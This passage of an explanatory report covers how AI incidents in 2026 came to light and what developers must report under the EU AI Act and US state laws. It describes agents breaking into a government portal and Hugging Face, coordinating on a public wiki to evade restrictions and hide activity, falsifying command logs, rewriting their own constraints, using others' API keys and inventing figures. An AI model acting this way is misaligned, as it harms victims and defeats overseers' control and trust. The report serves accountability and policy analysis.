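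## How late did AI incidents become public in 2026, and who revealed them?

Britain's Ministry of Defence needed a court order to keep its data loss secret because journalists had found out about it. The AI companies whose incidents became public in 2026 could usually keep them secret by saying nothing, since few outsiders knew about them.

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorisation in a way that could have caused harm. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved *agents*, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by searching websites and running programs. Before releasing a model, a company trains it on huge numbers of practice tasks and evaluates it on others. Agents working on these tasks got into other people's computers or wrote on their websites without permission.

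### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked an experimental agent about government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published figures, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of a government website and retrieved internal files. Services Australia, the agency whose slow breach notices auditors had criticised, runs the website, which publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's later statement, the model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

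This case has the best record of any AI incident of the year. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which Senator Fatima Payman had asked for. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, built a timeline from them. With the date of publication added, it divides the delay like this:

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days | Who could have shortened it |
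|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI, or the government if it had noticed |
| Internal record to first notice | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| First notice to publication | 10 to 24 September | 14 | Mainly the government |
| Whole delay | 19 June to 24 September | 97 | |

Other accounts give different dates. The breach happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* records that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, gave the earlier date when he announced the breach in New York, probably because of the time difference. He spoke on Wednesday 23 September, which was already Thursday in Australia. Some reports wrongly put the breach in July. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual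 email to Australian government* says in one paragraph that OpenAI discovered the breach in July and in another that it did so in mid-August. The tabled documents support only the August date.

OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the 97 days. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but somebody there may have found it a little earlier. If so, the company took slightly less than 54 days to find the breach and longer to report it. The government also missed the intrusion into its own website for all 83 days before OpenAI's email. Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

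Only OpenAI could have shortened the next 29 days of delay. On 1 September, 20 days after the internal record, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of reporting by Guardian Australia, rightly treats this as a missed opportunity, though Altman may not have known about the breach.

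OpenAI sent its first notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. In five paragraphs signed off "Best", OpenAI explained that one of its models had found a flaw in the website and read internal files. But it presented this as a "security vulnerability" that the agency should look into, and somebody sorting the day's tips could easily have taken it for a routine report. Guardian Australia later found that staff had used AI to write parts of the email, although people checked the final text. Sending it to that mailbox did more harm than using AI to write it, since OpenAI has an Australian team that could have telephoned.

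OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords and similar keys. Officials repeated this assurance in a written briefing for the minister on 18 September. But on 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the version that IT-Online reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, or the security team may have got it wrong.

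### The government's fourteen days

The tabled messages show what happened in the last two weeks. Staff at Services Australia opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September with help from their own security testers, and rated the impact as "low". That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

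The news reached the minister's advisers on 17 September, and Gallagher held a formal meeting about it on the 18th. Her team told the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers on Saturday the 19th, nine days after the email. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier in the year to advise on this kind of problem, also found out that day, five days before the public.

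Officials also worried that OpenAI would publish first. On the morning of 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff noticed that the company had just disclosed six incidents in other countries and promised to publish others within days, once they were ready. The staffer asked Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, whether OpenAI would report this one publicly. McDonald later texted the minister's office that he would seek agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

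There was a good reason for this, since his team was still reviewing logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, and an early announcement might have been wrong. But the agreement he wanted would also have let the government delay the company's disclosure indefinitely. Other messages suggest that the government was also concerned about appearances. On 19 September the minister's representative suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

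The usual reason for staying silent about a flaw is that publication would help an attacker. That reason was strong only until the portal went offline on the evening of 15 September. Describing the flaw in public before then would have been reckless, because anyone who found it could exploit it. Afterwards, a short statement would have given an attacker little help. The government could reasonably have taken a few more days to check the logs, but it is hard to see why it needed nine days.

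Those nine days probably did little harm. The portal held no individual records, so there were no patients to warn. The delay mainly affected the owners of similar websites, who could have been checking their own logs. OpenAI's 29-day delay was more dangerous. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and OpenAI had it on record for the last 34. Services Australia closed it less than six days after the email arrived, including a weekend and a day and a half in which nobody had read the message.

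OpenAI's apology covered agents' activity on three other Australian websites, belonging to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI described these cases as less serious, and the material downloaded from the institute seems to have been public already. TechRadar reports that the company later added a fifth case, involving a fire-history service run by the national parks authority in New South Wales.

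At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman did not attend.

### The German wiki

OpenAI did at least tell Services Australia before anyone else found out. In an earlier case, outsiders found its agents first.

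DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting there on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. As the moderator kept deleting pages, they made backup copies under names that he would reach last. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

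The agents used the wiki as a message board, posting answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them, along with tips for getting round its restrictions and hiding what they were doing. Reuters, which broke the story, reported 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the messages in late August. They had been searching for other traces of stray agents online since the attack on Hugging Face in July. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to suggest kinds of websites that agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included old wikis. They and two colleagues then rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI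 to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their data so others could check the work, and Simon Willison, a software developer, turned it into a searchable database within hours.

Showing that the posts came from AI agents was fairly easy, because no person types at that speed. Showing that they were OpenAI's agents was harder. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* and other summaries of the Reuters story describe several clues:

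- About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence, because anyone can choose a username.
- Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud computers. OpenAI sometimes uses these, but so do a great many other companies.
- The posts dealt with technical problems like those that AI companies use to train and test their models. That points to an AI company, though not to a particular one.
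- Visitors apparently connected with OpenAI came to the wiki, and the activity then stopped abruptly.

The last clue is the strongest. A prankster could have picked the names, and OpenAI's staff might have gone to look at a prank, but a prankster would have had no obvious reason to stop just then. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Together, this evidence made a strong case before the company had admitted anything.

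OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. The story came out on Friday 4 September, and on Saturday OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It described the incident as *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system had not followed human intentions.

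That settled whose agents they were, but *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company did not say what it had known or when. If its staff stopped the agents on 22 June, somebody there knew 74 days before publication. Reuters' sources spoke of weeks, which suggests a later date. Both could be right, since the engineers who stop a misbehaving test do not always tell the people who decide what to publish.

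According to the same sources, some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The denial does not address unnamed employees' claim that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

Willison could not see why OpenAI would cover up something that was on public websites. His doubt is reasonable, but hardly anybody visited this wiki, and the one person known to have noticed the posts took them for spam. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI about similar incidents, which gave it an opportunity to mention the case. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

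OpenAI had announced no date or condition for publishing the wiki case, which looks more like suppression than delay by the test for government papers. The main evidence against suppression is that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when. If OpenAI sent it in July or August, the company had told a regulator without telling the public. If it sent the report on 5 September, the report is only weak evidence against suppression.

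### Five other cases

The company responsible for an incident was usually not the first to reveal it. The table compares the wiki case with the other main cases, except Medicare.

| Case | Event | Internal discovery | Notification | Publication | First revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May | Unknown, perhaps by 22 June | Unknown, but the European Commission had a report by 7 September | 4 September | Reuters and outside researchers |
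| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| Test breaches (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | Transluce, an AI research group, and the press |
| Google's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A newspaper, after which Google confirmed it |
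| Meta's incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Publication dates are usually easy to find because newspapers and company websites show them. The date a company discovered an incident normally has to come from the company. Many of these dates are unknown, and without them nobody can tell whether a company was slow to notice an incident or kept quiet about it. The Australian documents are exceptional because a senator could ask a government for its correspondence, a power she did not have over OpenAI.

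Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, was attacked by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own dates. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July, and the company connected them with the attack the next day. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, which is quick by the standards of this history.

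But OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its internal teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal system. It repaired the system and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began less than a week later. The managers handling the July incident had not understood what the team had seen in May. OpenAI disclosed the attack promptly, but for about six weeks before that, some of its staff had known of warning signs that did not reach the people who needed them.

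The first disclosure was also incomplete. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) reports that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, during the same spree. OpenAI later said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, where it had found no broader effects. On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that rogue OpenAI agents had reached a dozen more websites, news that again came from outside researchers.

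Anthropic is the only organisation in the table that was the first to reveal its own case. Three versions of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, because a configuration error gave the models unintended internet access. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and that the tests went back to April. If the earliest breach was in April, the delay was between three and four months, about as long as in the Medicare case. The Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to the whole industry, so Anthropic had reason to expect questions.

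OpenAI has also voluntarily disclosed some cases, including the six that worried the Australian officials. It did so two weeks after the wiki story, so it is hard to know whether they would have become public otherwise.

### What METR could see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling such models. They spent six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August. METR said it took no payment for the work.

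MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal the answers. Some agents also falsified records of the commands they had run. The investigators found at least one instance of this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though they described it as small in scale.

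These findings reflected badly on OpenAI, which suggests that the investigators were free to report bad news about the period they studied. But they looked mainly at activity between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They did not review how OpenAI had conducted its investigation. They also did not determine when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving, which is the most important date for measuring a disclosure delay.

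Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own investigation on 9 September, also pointed out that the outside researchers could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it. He claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. OpenAI's own dates partly support this claim, since a team had seen the warning signs in May, but they do not show that anyone who understood the danger chose to continue the tests.

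Several critics objected to the arrangement, under which OpenAI had set the terms of the review. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane-crash inquiry whose investigators get a few days with the logs after the wreckage has gone. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they examine for future access and so have to consider how hard to push. There is no sign that METR softened its findings. Such dependence is more likely to limit the questions an investigator is allowed to ask, and the terms of this review did not cover what OpenAI knew and when.

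The published record on that point therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admission about the team in late May was against its interest, so it is probably true. There may have been other early sightings that it did not mention.

### Late detection, fact-checking and missing standards

OpenAI has explained its delays in three ways, and the dates support some of these explanations better than others.

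Late detection accounts for 54 of the 97 days in the Medicare delay. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it started after the Hugging Face attack. The review probably did not begin before 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to that attack. If so, nobody was looking for about 31 days, and the search took about 23. That is not slow for a search of that size, but the first 31 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI was running an experimental model with reduced safeguards and live internet access. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review. If that is right, earlier investment in monitoring could have removed more than half of the delay.

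Late detection explains much less of the delay in the wiki case. If OpenAI's staff visited the site and shut the agents down in June, they had detected the agents within a month, and the delay came after that.

OpenAI says it spent the 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary because the review had turned up activity at several organisations, and a false alarm to a government would have been embarrassing and might have wasted a security team's week. But the agency confirmed the flaw four days after it opened the email. OpenAI could have notified the agency as soon as it knew its model had been somewhere it should not have been, and sent the details later. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even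 after 29 days, its notice still contained the assurance about credentials that OpenAI later contradicted.

OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face attack the day after it made the connection, although that case was far more complicated. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and people were looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing in its own case. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but if fact-checking had determined the timing, the Hugging Face disclosure should have taken longer.

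OpenAI's remaining explanation is that no agreed standard existed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company wrote that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and use, and promised to publish its own framework. This was a fair description of the rules in the United States, where no law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the transparency laws passed there so far would not cover such events.

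The lack of a standard can explain why a company is unsure what to publish, but it does little to explain why a company would not tell the victim. OpenAI's email to a mailbox for tip-offs resembled the private report that begins a coordinated disclosure. That practice suits a bystander who happens to notice a flaw, but OpenAI's own model had exploited this one, and the agency needed to know what the model had taken as well as what to repair.

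The wiki incident is the better example of a gap in the rules. The agents were writing on pages that anyone could edit, no personal data seems to have been involved, and experts disagreed about whether it was hacking at all. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought it was attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. A company could honestly have been unsure which authority, if any, to notify. The moderator, who had spent part of June deleting the agents' pages, should have been a more obvious person to notify.

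## What must AI developers now report, and to whom?

AI companies already had some legal duties to report incidents to governments when OpenAI said in September 2026 that they had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The European Union's AI Act had applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly cover very serious harm, so a company can often comply without telling anyone that its agent has broken into a website.

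### What counts as an incident

The three American laws follow one template. They apply to developers of *frontier models*, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and require them to report any *critical safety incident*. The text of SB 53, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry, covers four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
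- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred, and it requires evidence that a disaster on that scale has become more likely.

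New York's reporting trigger was originally broader. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 also covered a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the bill brought some key definitions into line with California's. Illinois' SB 315 closely follows both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

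The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report *serious incidents* "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

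A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. A company that signs it has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

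| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident or, under the code, serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
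| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
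| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, or none | The public | A report on each chosen case | None |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When the reporting period starts also matters. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigators finished. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the RAISE Act's reporting section, makes that argument harder because its 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. An official version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final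 passage also uses a reasonable-belief standard.

All three laws let developers amend a report later, so they can file before they know everything. OpenAI spent 29 days checking the facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare portal. New York's rule would not have let it wait that long to report a critical safety incident.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones must report too. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. But a state has to sue to collect the money, and a company might fear the publicity more than the fine. New York's higher figure for repeat violations comes from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the Illinois figures come from Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

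### Why a report to a regulator may stay secret

When a company reports an incident to a regulator, the report may never be made public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists have no right to see them. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The exemptions also cover the summaries that large developers must submit, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The public might learn a lot from these summaries, since the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

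California's legislators argued that making a report public could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy while a flaw remains unfixed. Companies may also be franker in a confidential report. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports about flaws repaired years ago.

The public will learn little from the yearly summaries. They must be anonymised and aggregated, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models of this size, so officials may have to remove nearly all the detail to keep a case anonymous. An incident in January 2027 might first appear in New York's summary a year later and in Illinois' two years later, and only as part of a total.

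None of the three states' reporting sections requires the developer to tell the victim. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the portal breach only to California, Services Australia might have heard nothing.

Companies can still publish their own accounts, and members of the public can file reports. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could have reported them to California, which must review reports from developers but is not required to review those from the public.

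The only known filing from 2026 is OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the wiki. The AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information they receive. No filing under SB 53 is publicly known, but this is very weak evidence that there have been none, because a filing would be confidential. California's first annual summary may show how many the state has reviewed.

The United States has no equivalent national system for reporting these incidents. OpenAI is working on proposals for one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Each of the state laws lets officials accept compliance with a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict, though New York would still receive copies of the reports.

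### OpenAI's framework

On 16 September, 12 days after the wiki story, OpenAI published its own voluntary rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They cover far more than the laws do, because they apply to behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, even if nobody was harmed.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They sort cases into three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little further work within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. A large investigation has no fixed timetable and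 may include notifying third parties or a broader safety review.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that in one, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. In another, a model looking for earnings figures searched for other people's exposed API keys (passwords that let programs use a service) and used them without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. In a third, agents used a software repository as a message board, much as others had used the wiki.

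OpenAI warned that these individual cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. Incidents can also surface long after they happen. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months, but The Indian Express dates one to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file. The two accounts could both be right if OpenAI discovered the case months later. In that case, the framework's targets could not have shortened the delay before discovery, because staff cannot flag a case they haven't noticed.

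The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to publish several cases together. It now intends to publish some cases before it has solved the underlying problem, which should help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models.

The main weakness is that OpenAI's own technical staff decide which cases become public, although employees can ask for one to be. OpenAI plans to develop "more objective" criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, which suggests that the present ones leave a lot to judgement. Unless OpenAI publishes how many cases employees flag, outsiders can't tell how selective it has been.

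OpenAI also decides which track a case goes on, and therefore whether it has a deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), large investigations are meant for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one. So the incidents most likely to have victims have no target date. Some flexibility is reasonable because a victim may need time to fix a security flaw, but Google's Project Zero allows for that with a default date and short extensions, and OpenAI could do the same.

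SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it manages catastrophic risks and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on such incidents, including external reporting. But the six- and twelve-day targets are in the separate voluntary framework, so OpenAI probably would not break the law by missing them.

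### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, Google and Meta are almost certainly large enough for the state laws to apply in full. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the EU code in 2025 and so accepted its deadlines. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay. It has more room than the signatories to argue about what counts as undue delay.

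The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they happened. There is no clear sign that any of the three has promised the public a disclosure timetable like OpenAI's. Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper revealed it. OpenAI hopes other companies will adopt similar standards, but until they do, a company that publishes its failures promptly will look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

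### Two incidents under each rule

The Medicare portal and German wiki incidents are useful tests of these rules because neither caused deaths or large losses. The table gives the date by which OpenAI would have had to report each incident if the rule had been in force and had covered it. For the portal, the deadline is counted from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had the breach on record. For the wiki, it is counted from 22 June, when the main activity stopped, assuming that OpenAI's staff stopped it. The table also assumes that the models were large enough for the state laws to apply.

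| Rule | Agent in the government portal | Agents on the public wiki |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Arguable, by 17 August | Doubtful, by 27 June |
| California | Probably outside, otherwise by 27 August | Arguable, by 7 July |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably outside, otherwise by 15 August | Arguable, by 25 June |
| OpenAI's framework, from 16 September | Covered, but probably with no deadline | Covered, perhaps with no deadline |
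| What happened | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | Outsiders revealed it on 4 September |

The portal breach was an unauthorised intrusion into a government's computers, but it hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 mentions cyberattacks by unsupervised models only as one way of causing a catastrophe. The deception clause would not apply either, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and there is no public evidence that it did.

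The EU code comes closer to covering this case because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could reply that Services Australia rated the impact as low, that the victim was outside Europe, and that the model was for internal use only, whereas the Act mainly covers models on the European market. Australia's data-breach law would not have helped, since the portal held no individual records. Australia's planned 2027 AI law will come too late for this case. A duty to tell the victim promptly would have helped Services Australia more than any of the deadlines in the table.

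The wiki is a closer case under American law, although it did less obvious damage. The agents exchanged tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity, and their tasks were apparently not designed to provoke this. That fits the first part of the deception clause. It is less clear whether the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Posting answers on a nearly abandoned website is far less serious than killing 50 people, but large numbers of agents cooperating to avoid supervision could be evidence that a developer is losing control of them.

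Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project is probably right that the American laws would not cover the wiki, because a company could reasonably decide that the agents' behaviour did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. But the company makes that decision first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn about the case.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that an "agent-filled wiki" doesn't fit cleanly into either of the European code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. Anyone could edit the pages, so it is debatable whether the agents breached any security there. OpenAI sent the Commission a report anyway, which may mean it thought the code applied or was just being cautious.

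OpenAI's framework clearly covers both incidents. The portal incident would probably have needed a large investigation because it involved an outside organisation. The wiki incident might have needed only a minor one, unless OpenAI counted the site and its moderator as affected third parties. If staff had flagged the wiki incident on 22 June and chosen the minor track, publication would have been due in early July under the twelve-day target, about two months before Reuters reported the incident.

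### Employees who report what the company doesn't

If a company conceals an incident, the authorities may have to learn about it from an employee. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against *covered employees* or using contracts to silence them. A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

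The protection covers only disclosures to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, so this part of the law would not protect the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own reports.

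An employee who went to the Attorney General about the wiki would need only reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was required to report it, not proof. An employee who thought OpenAI's silence was wrong but lawful would have no protection under this chapter unless the danger was catastrophic. Other staff, such as an engineer with no safety duties, can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation.

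Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Such a channel might have helped the OpenAI staff who saw the warning signs in May, though it covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law.

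Illinois protects employees too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential reporting channels for those who raise safety concerns. Accounts differ on whether New York's law protects whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped this protection, while AI Law Wiki lists it as a provision. MultiState's account is more convincing because it compares the final law with earlier drafts. If it is right, employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

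The EU's whistleblower directive gives broader protection. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But a researcher in San Francisco probably could not rely on it against an American employer.

### Incidents in governments' own use of AI

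These laws mostly apply to companies, so a government agency whose AI agent broke into somebody else's website would usually not have to report the break-in. The Illinois text limits "person", and therefore "developer", to nongovernmental bodies. New York exempts Empire AI, a research consortium partly funded by the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

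A company that supplies a model to the American government may still have to report an incident. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but a loss of control that kills or injures someone counts as a critical safety incident whether or not it involves such a risk. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could stop a developer from telling California about a death that it would otherwise have to report within 15 days.

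## How could a late incident report be checked?

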